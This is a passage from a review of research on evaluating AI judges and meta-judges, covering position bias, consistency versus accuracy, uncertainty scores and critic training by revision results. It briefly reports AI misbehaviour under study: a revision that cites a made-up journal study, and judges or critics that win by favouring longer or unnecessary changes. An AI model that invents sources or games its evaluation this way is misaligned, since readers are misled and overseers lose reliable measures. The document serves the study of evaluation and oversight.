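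They first tested this in a simulation. All the simulated judges chose the human's winner in exactly 60% of pairs, but some spread their errors evenly, while others made more of them on pairs that were far apart. The rankings became much less accurate as more of the errors fell on distant pairs.

Brocai and Becker then had six small models compare pairs of texts, with each pair shown in both orders. The texts were 200 school reading passages, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays, which people had graded from 1 to 6. The table shows how often each model gave the same verdict on the reading passages when the order changed, and how closely its ranking matched the teachers'.

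| Judge | Same verdict, all pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Most distant quarter | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |

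Gemma-3-4B gave contradictory verdicts on 78% of pairs, always by choosing whichever text came first, but its ranking was almost as good as GPT-5.4-nano's. The contradictions counted as ties, and its verdicts on clearer pairs were enough to recover a rough order. Gemma-3-12B had the best ranking despite being the second least consistent overall.

Across both sets of texts, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on the most distant pairs and at 0.25 with consistency on the closest ones. Its correlation with consistency on all pairs was 0.56, which was not statistically significant. With only 12 results, two from each model, this analysis could easily fail to detect a moderate relationship. Researchers also need human scores to know which pairs are distant, and once they have those scores, they can more simply compare the two rankings directly, as Brocai and Becker recommend.

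Which pairs matter most depends on what the meta-judge is for. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* uses only the best and worst of 11 judgments for training, so mistakes on close pairs should do fairly little damage. Someone choosing between two good evaluators needs a meta-judge that gets close pairs right, and Brocai and Becker accept that these pairs will matter more as judges improve. The right test also depends on whether anyone will use the individual verdicts. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which is about judges of search results, recommends checking agreement on individual labels as well as on the ranking of systems, because a good ranking can hide unreliable labels.

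Researchers testing a meta-judge could therefore ask experts how strongly they prefer one judgment over the other, then report the meta-judge's agreement with the experts separately for clear and close pairs. Brocai and Becker mention a similar idea but caution that people may not be able to estimate closeness reliably.

### Consistent but wrong

Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy because it requires no human labels, but a judge can repeat the same wrong verdict every time. Tiwari (2026) demonstrated this in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* with two small judge models that ran locally and scored responses one at a time. GPT-2, a tiny, outdated model, answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people and both judges scored the 300 responses from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every response three times.

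| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points |

The more consistent judge was less accurate. Both judges scored too generously, Llama by 23 points on average and Qwen by almost ten. The human scorers agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between any two people, so disagreement among them can't explain the judges' higher scores. Results also varied by subject. In mathematics, the correlation with human scores was 0.51 for Qwen and 0.03 for Llama.

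Agreement between models can mislead in the same way. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, higher than either judge's correlation with people. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) attributes such agreement to shared surface preferences and finds that giving judges the same rubric structure can inflate it further. Two meta-judges that use the same rubric could therefore agree more often with each other but no more often with experts.

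Together with Gemma-3-4B's results, this suggests that checking a judge's consistency is a poor substitute for comparing it with human judgment. A judge that changes many verdicts can still rank texts reasonably well, and one that hardly ever changes its scores can give scores far from the human ones.

### Modeling the errors in human labels

The usual agreement rate treats the human label as correct. *BayesJudge* treats it as evidence, and estimates the errors of people and models together. For each pair of responses, the method estimates a preference, θ, and a tendency to tie, τ. These give three probabilities, each divided by their sum so that they add up to 1:

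- A is better: e^θ
- tie: e^τ
- B is better: e^−θ

Each person has a table of error rates, which gives the probability that they choose each label when the underlying verdict is A, B or a tie. A careful expert might choose the matching label 90% of the time. If a person always answers "A", every row of their table gives A a probability of 100%, so their labels hardly affect the estimates.

A model has a position bias, β, which adds to θ when A comes first and subtracts from it when A comes second. The log-odds of A against B are 2θ + 2β in the first order and 2θ − 2β in the second, so both orders are needed to separate θ from β. Suppose that, leaving ties aside, the model gives A an 80% chance when A comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so θ is (1.39 + 0.41) / 4 = 0.45 and β is (1.39 − 0.41) / 4 = 0.245. Without the position bias, the model would give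 A a 71% chance.

Zhang and colleagues accurately recovered the error tables and position biases from 1,000 artificial pairs with known errors. When they recorded every tie as a forced choice, the estimated probability of a tie was still ten percentage points too low after all 1,000 pairs.

They then used SummEval, a collection of news summaries scored by three experts and five crowdworkers. They converted the scores into comparisons and added verdicts by GPT-4o-mini, which saw the summaries in both orders. As a test, they hid one person's labels and predicted them from everyone else's.

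| Method | Experts' labels predicted | Crowdworkers' labels predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.8% | 64.7% |
| BayesJudge with people only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| BayesJudge with GPT-4o-mini only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| BayesJudge with both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Adding the model moved the estimates much closer to the experts' judgments and much further from the crowdworkers'. The majority vote did the reverse, which is unsurprising when most of the people are crowdworkers. "Agrees with human judgment" can therefore mean quite different things, so a study of a meta-judge needs to specify whose judgment it used. The statistics can't show which group is right. If the experts are right, a model's verdicts can help correct noisy human labels, but testing the model against labels built with its own verdicts would be circular.

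BayesJudge also estimates how uncertain each verdict is. People disagreed roughly twice as much on the most uncertain fifth of pairs as on the least uncertain fifth. Part of this relationship probably arises because the method uses the human labels to estimate the uncertainty.

For pairs of judgments, the method would need several experts to label overlapping sets of pairs, with ties allowed. The current version corrects the model only for position bias. If GPT-4o-mini preferred long judgments whichever order they appeared in, that preference would become part of θ unless the human labels offset it.

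### How far to trust a single verdict

A meta-judge that agrees with experts on 82% of pairs may be nearly certain to be right on some and no better than a coin toss on others. Knowing which are which would allow people to review only the doubtful ones. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a risk score for single decisions by a panel of models, which requires no human labels. They call it SCUR, and it combines up to three warning signs:

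1. **Uncertainty (U):** The panel as a whole doesn't clearly prefer either response.
2. **Mismatch (C):** Individual models' probabilities differ from what the other models' answers would predict, or are themselves uncertain.
3. **Sensitivity (S):** The probabilities tend to change when the researchers swap the responses or alter the rubric.

Ba and colleagues convert each sign into a percentile by comparing it with other unlabelled items, then combine the percentiles:

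risk = 1 − [(1 − U) × (1 − C) × (1 − S)]^(1/3)

For one pair in LLMBar, the percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, so the risk was 1 − (0.159 × 0.222 × 0.246)^(1/3) = 0.79. The panel had chosen the wrong response. In another case, from Chatbot Arena, the panel was unanimous and wrong. Its uncertainty and mismatch were unremarkable, but its sensitivity was at the top of the range, so the risk was 0.97.

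Ba and colleagues tested the score on five sets of items with known answers. The table shows the panel's error rate on all items and on the half with the lowest risk. The middle column uses a simpler measure of risk, the uncertainty of the panel's average probability.

| Test set | All items | Lowest-risk half, simple measure | Lowest-risk half, SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 22.9% | 19.5% |
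| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23.0% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 29.0% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 19.0% | 16.0% |
| Average | 26.9% | 17.4% | 14.7% |

The simple measure provides most of the benefit, reducing the average error rate by 9.5 points, and SCUR reduces it by another 2.7 points. The results for LLMBar and LLMEval² are less certain because the tests used only 83 and 40 items, respectively.

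SCUR also separated right from wrong verdicts better than the simpler measures when at least 80% of the panel agreed. This is useful because a policy of reviewing only disagreements would miss errors the panel agrees on. But the risk score comes entirely from the models' own behavior, so if they all confidently make the same mistake under every change to the prompt, the score will still be low. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Computing the score also requires the probabilities behind the verdicts, which not every provider supplies.

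An operator could apply the same procedure to a panel of meta-judges by swapping the two judgments and varying the rubric. People would still have to label a random sample of the low-risk pairs to find out how many errors remain.

### Do newer models judge better?

Progress in AI may not solve much of this, since a test on research proposals suggests that improvement in judging can lag well behind improvement in other abilities. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. As with pairs of judgments, a computer usually can't check which proposal is better. But research proposals are not the output of evaluators, so the test is evidence about ordinary judging, not meta-judging.

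Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts that each described a research problem. Four of ten researchers rated the proposals for each prompt from 1 to 5. They rated alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues tested the labels by checking how often the labels matched the ratings of the two researchers in the other pair.

At first, the labels matched only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, agreement across all labels fell slightly to 49%, but it rose from 59% to 68% among labels for which the researcher reported strong confidence. The 68% is based on only 65 comparisons. Discussion therefore seems to have helped only when combined with the filter for confidence.

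The final test contains 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and rated them at least two points apart. Other researchers' ratings favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. For many pairs, that estimate combines ratings from two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The models made the right choice about 41% to 60% of the time, with a margin of roughly ten points either way. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best and was the only one above chance, and only narrowly. It scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the most. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models at long practical tasks, scored close to chance. When Fable 5 rated each proposal alone, its ratings implied the right choice 58% of the time, so comparing the proposals directly gave it almost no advantage.

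The models came out between late 2025 and summer 2026. Apart from Fable 5, the later ones showed no clear advantage over the earlier ones, but a test with only 92 pairs could easily miss a modest improvement.

The results are worrying partly because the filters kept only pairs that a researcher considered clear. By Brocai and Becker's argument, errors on those pairs do the most damage to a ranking. But the human standard also has weaknesses. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to individually rate the proposals for five prompts, or about six minutes per proposal, plus an hour for discussion. Their first impressions may not predict which research would succeed.

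The models' sensitivity to the order of the proposals could affect meta-judges too. Swapping the order changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models with larger changes tended to score worse, even after averaging over both orders. By contrast, Lukassen and colleagues found that recent models hardly ever changed their verdicts, probably because one response in each pair was known to be better.

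The models also did worse when both proposals answered the same prompt. Under the rubric, they were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the prompt, but they relied on this in their explanations for 42% of such pairs, compared with 5% of pairs from different prompts. Removing the prompt raised their accuracy on the same-prompt pairs by 17 points, though the size of this effect is very uncertain because there were only 18 such pairs. A meta-judge always compares two judgments of the same response, so it may likewise favor the judgment that more directly addresses the user's question over the one that better evaluates the response. To test this, experts would have to label pairs of judgments, and the meta-judge would have to compare the same pairs with and without the question.

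## Testing preferred evaluations by their results

Researchers can test which of two judgments is better by using both and comparing the results, instead of asking people. In the rice example, they could ask the model that wrote the 650-gram answer to revise that answer twice, once using judgment A and once using judgment B. A revision that follows A should give 750 grams, while one that follows B will probably still give 650 grams but add cooking instructions.

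The results compared can be revisions, the accuracy of judges trained on the preferred judgments, or answers that someone can mark. The main experiments below used judgments or critiques directly, so they require less extrapolation from ordinary judging than most of the evidence on meta-judges does. But each measures usefulness for only one purpose.

### Rewarding critiques for better revisions

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, trained critics to write critiques that lead to better revisions. They call the method refinement-oriented critique optimization, or RCO:

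1. A model answers a question.
2. A critic writes four critiques of the response.
3. The first model revises its response five times for each critique.
4. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares each revision with the original response in both orders.

Each critique therefore gets ten verdicts. A verdict counts as 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the original. The critique's utility is the average of these scores. For example, seven wins, two ties and one loss give a utility of 0.8.

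Training makes useful critiques more likely. The ideal new probability of a critique is proportional to:

old probability × e^(utility / 0.1)

If the critic was equally likely to write two critiques with utilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the first should become e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the second.

Yu and colleagues compared this with training on pairwise choices between critiques, which they call DPCO. Qwen2.5-72B served as a meta-judge, reading two critiques of the same response and picking the better one for accuracy, clarity, constructiveness, objectivity, thoroughness and tone, with special attention to the suggestions for improvement. The experiment therefore compares Qwen2.5-72B as a judge of revisions with the same model as a judge of critiques.

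They trained five critics with each method and tested them on 2,500 new questions. GPT-4 compared each revision with the original response. The table shows the average utility, multiplied by 100, for the critic based on Llama-3-8B. The first column shows the results when the models revised their responses without a critique.

| Task | No critique | Untrained critic | DPCO critic | RCO critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
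| Dialogue | 75.2 | 75.8 | 68.7 | 87.0 |
| Summarization | 77.6 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| Question answering | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 94.2 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 69.8 | 63.8 | 76.2 |
| Code | 65.8 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 78.3 |
| Overall | 72.6 | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |

Training this critic on the meta-judge's choices made its critiques less useful overall, leaving them hardly better than no critique. But DPCO helped some of the other critics. Averaged over all five critics, utility was 70.7 without training, 73.3 with DPCO and 81.0 with RCO.

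RCO had an advantage in this test because it trains critics to score well on the same measure. GPT-4 also used the same comparison prompts as the judge in training. Benchmarks with known answers are a fairer test, and on these RCO beat DPCO in all 50 combinations of critic and benchmark, sometimes by a tiny margin. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 42% of the original answers were correct. Revision without a critique raised this to 54%. With critiques from the Llama-3-8B critic, it reached 58% without critic training, 61% with DPCO and 71% with RCO.

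The two methods also train the critic differently. RCO uses the size of each critique's utility, while DPCO uses only which of two critiques was preferred. Some of RCO's advantage may come from this difference, and training on pairs selected by utility would show how much. Still, the comparison is some of the most direct evidence that a meta-judge's preferences can be a poor guide to which critiques help.

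### The critiques people prefer

Yu and colleagues also asked three PhD students to compare critiques of 200 responses, 40 for each task. The students separately chose between revisions that Llama-2-7B, a small model, wrote using those critiques. The table shows the RCO critic's lead over three other critics, which is its share of wins minus its share of losses, in percentage points.

| Task | Untrained: critiques | Untrained: revisions | DPCO: critiques | DPCO: revisions | Llama-3-70B: critiques | Llama-3-70B: revisions |
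|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | +30.0 | +32.5 | −17.5 | −7.5 | +72.5 | +12.5 |
| Summarization | +45.0 | +32.5 | +20.0 | +10.0 | +65.0 | +25.0 |
| Question answering | +20.0 | −5.0 | −7.5 | +10.0 | +67.5 | +40.0 |
| Mathematics | +30.0 | +40.0 | +20.0 | +37.5 | +10.0 | +17.5 |
| Code | +30.0 | +12.5 | +27.5 | +52.5 | +37.5 | +2.5 |
| Overall | +31.0 | +22.5 | +8.5 | +20.5 | +50.5 | +19.5 |

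The students liked critiques from the DPCO critic almost as much as those from the RCO critic, and they clearly disliked those from Llama-3-70B. But all three rivals led to about equally good revisions. Yu and colleagues conclude that the critiques people prefer don't necessarily lead to better revisions.

Still, the critic whose critiques were preferred also had the preferred revisions in 13 of the 15 combinations of task and rival, and the two exceptions are small enough to be chance. But the size of its lead in critiques only weakly predicted the size of its lead in revisions, with a correlation of about 0.39 across the 15 combinations. Each lead is based on 40 comparisons, so random error probably lowers this correlation.

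Part of the mismatch may come from the students' labels. Any two students agreed on about 61% of the critique comparisons and 77% of the revision comparisons, with ties allowed. People apparently find it easier to agree on which answer is better than on which critique is better, which supports testing critiques by their results.

The DPCO critiques tended to be thorough but vague, and sometimes they were wrong. One question was what material a steel rocking chair is made of. The DPCO critique advised adding evidence, such as citations to academic studies, and the revision cited an unnamed study in the "Journal of Materials Science", which Yu and colleagues describe as a hallucination. When a user asked for a recipe for koldskål, a cold Danish buttermilk dessert, the DPCO critique described it as a soup with pickled vegetables, and the revised recipe included pickled cabbage and carrots.

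### Choosing judgments to train a judge

Another way to test a choice between judgments is to train a judge on the preferred ones and measure its accuracy. As a side effect, RCO raised the Llama-3-8B critic's accuracy on RewardBench, the set of response comparisons with known answers, from 69.7% to 77.6%, whereas DPCO lowered it to 65.6%.

Self-Rationalization, a method from 2024, trained a judge this way on purpose. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, so the scores are now only of historical interest, but the experiment compares several ways of choosing the preferred judgment. After initial training as a judge, the model wrote ten judgments of each response, each with reasons followed by a score from 1 to 5. The researchers then formed pairs of a preferred and a rejected judgment in one of three ways:

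- **Known answer:** The preferred judgment gives the score in the dataset, and the rejected one gives another score.
- **Meta-judge:** The model rates each of its own judgments from 1 to 5 for accuracy and reasoning, and the higher-rated judgment wins.
- **Majority vote:** The preferred judgment gives the most common of the ten scores.

The meta-judge rated one judgment at a time, so only the resulting training data was pairwise. The researchers trained a separate judge on each kind of pair, again with direct preference optimization. The second column of results shows the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores on the BiGGen Bench benchmark.

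| Source of the training pairs | RewardBench accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial judge) | 68% | 0.49 |
| Meta-judge | 68% | 0.49 |
| Majority vote, scores at least 2 points apart | 72% | 0.51 |
| Known answer, at least 1 point apart | 73% | 0.46 |
| Known answer, at least 2 points apart | 75% | 0.52 |

Training on the meta-judge's choices produced no measurable improvement. The researchers found that the model couldn't meta-judge and favored judgments with higher scores, as the model in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did. A stronger meta-judge might have done better. Using known answers to choose between judgments worked best when the rejected score was clearly wrong. When the researchers also allowed pairs whose scores differed by only one point, accuracy on RewardBench still rose, but the correlation with human judgments fell below the initial judge's. If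 the right score is 2, a judgment that gives a 3 may be reasonable, and training the model to avoid it could do more harm than good.

Selecting by score tests the reasons only indirectly, through the tendency of wrong verdicts to come with reasons that support them. Mikhailov and colleagues had annotators read judges' reasons and work out which verdict they implied. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the reasons implied that verdict 87% of the time and the correct one only 2% of the time. These reasons also covered less of what human annotators had written than the reasons for correct verdicts did. Discarding judgments with wrong verdicts therefore removes many bad reasons, but it keeps any bad reasons given for correct verdicts.

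In Self-Rationalization, three volunteers also compared reasons from different judges that had given the same score. They preferred the trained judge's reasons to the initial judge's in 55% of cases. One published example shows why such preferences need checking. The task was to list medical inventions with an impact rating of at least 8, and the right answer was penicillin and the X-ray machine. The response listed both, but also included the stethoscope and the light bulb, which didn't qualify.

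Both judgments gave this response 1 out of 5, although a response that mixes right and wrong inventions should get 2 under the rubric. The first judgment falsely claimed that the response left out penicillin, and the second falsely claimed that it identified no invention correctly. All three volunteers still preferred the second judgment, mostly for its detail.

### Marking the answers of critics of critics

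Wen and colleagues studied second-level evaluation using multiple-choice questions, so they could mark the answer at every level as right or wrong. Two people answer a question and explain their reasoning. Two critics each read both responses and give their own answer with reasons. A critic of critics then reads everything and answers too.

Higher levels take more work, so Wen and colleagues compared them with votes that take equal effort. A critique of critiques takes five pieces of work: two responses, two critiques and the final step. The same effort can produce a vote among five responses, or a vote among three critiques of the same two responses. The table shows the share of correct answers on each set of 64 questions, with people in every role.

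| Questions | One response | Vote of five responses | One critique | Vote of three critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English exam | 49.11% | 55.80% | 58.13% | 60.78% | 60.94% |
| GAOKAO mathematics | 66.29% | 81.81% | 82.50% | 86.61% | 90.62% |
| GAOKAO Chinese | 71.56% | 79.69% | 78.65% | 84.38% | 84.38% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.00% | 78.12% | 75.00% | 77.08% | 79.69% |
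| Civil service exam | 69.69% | 83.59% | 84.38% | 84.90% | 85.94% |

(The GAOKAO is China's college entrance exam.)

In mathematics, critiques of critiques scored nine points higher than a vote among five responses. The critics of critics also did more than count the earlier answers, because a vote among the two responses and two critiques they had read would have scored only 81.25%.

The calculation counts every piece of work equally, which sometimes understates the method's advantage. On the Chinese questions, a response took 17.8 minutes, a critique 13.9 and a critique of critiques 10.3. The whole chain therefore took about 74 minutes, compared with 89 for five responses.

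Wen and colleagues added a third level for two sets of questions. Accuracy rose to 93.75% in mathematics and 67.19% in English, compared with 91.15% and 63.28% for the best voting results with equal effort. These differences are about two or three questions out of 64.

These results don't directly measure whether people can choose the better of two critiques. A critic of critics who ignores both critiques and solves the problem alone gets full credit. The researchers could have separated judging critiques from solving the problem by also asking participants which critique was better and comparing that choice with their final answer.

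### When people read AI critiques

Wen and colleagues next had people evaluate the output of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B on questions that the models answered better than the people did. The questions came from harder parts of GAOKAO mathematics and from an exam for students majoring in English. At each level, people read two outputs from the level below and all the earlier outputs.

| Questions and model | Person alone | Model alone | Person reads responses | Person also reads critiques | Person also reads critiques of critiques |
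|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In ten of 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the model outputs they had just read, by up to 8.6 points. The effect of the extra levels is less clear. Reading critiques as well as responses raised accuracy in three of four cases, but adding critiques of critiques lowered it in three of four. Because there were so few questions, each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points. The experiments also did not compare these results with votes that took equal effort.

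People can also beat a model without evaluating its reasoning. Recchia and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed earlier work in which a simple form of oversight seemed to help. They suggest that the oversight probably succeeded partly because people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and accepts the model's answers on the rest. If the model is right 65% of the time on every kind of question, the person scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65, or 72%. That beats the model by seven points, about as much as most of the leads Wen and colleagues found. If the model is right 95% of the time, the lead shrinks to one point, and the person still accepts every mistake on the other 80% of questions. The idea that Wen and colleagues' annotators did this is an inference, but the experiment can't rule it out.

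### When models fill every role

When models did every step, critiques and higher levels mostly did not do better than the original responses. Wen and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model answered correctly sometimes, but less than 70% of the time. The table shows the results for two small models.

| Questions | Gemma2 9B: response | Critique | Critique of critiques | Qwen2.5 14B: response | Critique | Critique of critiques |
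|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 22.8% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 31.7% | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 19.7% | 24.4% | 22.6% | 22.1% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 24.7% | 40.0% | 34.7% | 25.7% | 39.6% | 37.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 22.3% | 33.0% | 32.3% | 34.7% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 31.4% | 32.6% | 29.7% | 26.0% | 27.1% | 26.5% |

Critiques beat responses in every row, but the selection of questions may exaggerate the gap. Choosing questions on which the responses did badly also favors questions on which they were unlucky. Critiques of critiques beat ordinary critiques in only three of ten cases, each time by less than a point.

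Another of their results comes closer to pairwise meta-evaluation. When only one of the two critiques had the right answer, Gemma gave the right answer 46.5% of the time and Qwen 55.7%, where picking a critique at random would give 50%. When both critiques were right, Qwen was right 97.1% of the time, and when both were wrong, only 1.6%. Qwen therefore mostly repeated what the critiques agreed on and had little ability to pick the right one when they disagreed.

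Current models are far stronger and might do much better, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out. No one seems to have independently replicated the human experiments either.

### The reviser's own skill

A good critique can fail because the revising model can't interpret it, and a strong model may fix the fault without a critique. Yu and colleagues measured the utility of critiques from the five RCO critics when a weak or a strong model revised its own responses. The table shows how much the revising model mattered.

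| Critic | Llama-2-7B revises | Llama-3-70B revises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 87.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 70.0 | 92.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8 | 93.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.6 | 89.1 |
| Auto-J-13B | 68.5 | 91.9 |
| UltraCM-13B | 68.0 | 90.3 |

The Llama-3-8B critic ranked first with the weak reviser and last with the strong one. The two revisers started from different responses, so their difference in skill may not be the only cause of the change in ranking, and the differences in the last column are small. Still, a ranking of critics by their results need not hold for another reviser. Critiques can also make responses worse, as when the Llama-3-8B critic, before RCO training, lowered the strong reviser's score from 87.5 to 79.4.

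The first row of the table is an essential control because it separates the effect of a critique from improvements the reviser would have made anyway. On GSM8K, the untrained Llama-3-8B critic seemed to add 16 points to the accuracy of the original answers, but 12 of those points came from revision alone.

Critics trained with one reviser can still produce critiques that help another. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained critics of computer code to maximize how often one fixed model corrected its programs. They found that the critics also raised pass rates when a stronger model wrote the code. With repeated rounds of critique and revision, pass rates on one measure improved by up to 106.1% in relative terms. For example, a rise from 5% to just over 10% would be an improvement of that size. Xi, Huang and colleagues,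 in *Critique-RL*, also train a critic together with a model that writes responses, without needing a stronger model to label critiques.

### Tasks without a known answer

A person or a model has to judge whether a revised eulogy or business plan is better, because it can't be run like a program or marked against an answer key like an exam. If a model does the judging, its biases affect the result. In the rice example, a model biased toward long answers might prefer the revision that follows judgment B, with 650 grams and a paragraph about rinsing, which would make judgment B look useful.

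RCO didn't depend heavily on one particular judge. Yu and colleagues tried six judges in training. Five, including the critic itself, led to utilities between 82.6 and 84.7. The sixth, which was right only 54.2% of the time on RewardBench, led to a utility of 77.5. But they measured all these utilities with GPT-4, so a preference it shares with the training judges could have raised them.

Comparing the revision with the original can also reward unnecessary changes when the original is already good. Suppose the model had correctly answered 750 grams. If the critique was honest and listed no faults, the answer would stay the same, and the comparison would be a tie, for a utility of 0.5. A critique with a request for cooking advice could score 1 if the judge preferred the longer revision. Such a test should therefore include correct responses and count unnecessary changes as failures.

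Five revisions are also too few to rank two critiques reliably. If one critique leads to a better answer 80% of the time and another 60% of the time, then with five attempts each, the first will have more successes in only 64% of trials, the same number in 21%, and fewer in 14%. Even a perfect meta-judge would therefore seem wrong on some pairs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that five revisions may not be enough. Averages over many critiques are much more reliable than a single pair's result.

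### Correct critiques that nobody uses

The model can ignore a correct critique when it revises its answer. If it reads that 300 × 2.5 is 750 but only rewrites its explanation, the test counts judgment A as useless. A false critique can also get credit for a correct answer. For example, a critique that wrongly blames the scaling factor may prompt the model to redo the whole calculation and arrive at 750.

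Reading the revisions helps separate these cases. For each fault named in a critique, a person or model can check whether the fault exists, whether the revision addresses it and whether the answer improved. If the revision ignores a true criticism, that is stronger evidence of a weakness in the reviser than in the critic. MetaCritique's refinement test, which compared the revisions from two critiques of the same response, could use the same checks.

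Revision quality is the wrong result to measure for evaluators whose judgments aren't meant to lead to a revision, such as those that screen job applications or rank models for a leaderboard. These evaluators need to give correct verdicts, and their reasons matter mainly to people who want to check or contest those verdicts. A better test would be whether people who read the reasons can tell the right verdicts from the wrong ones.
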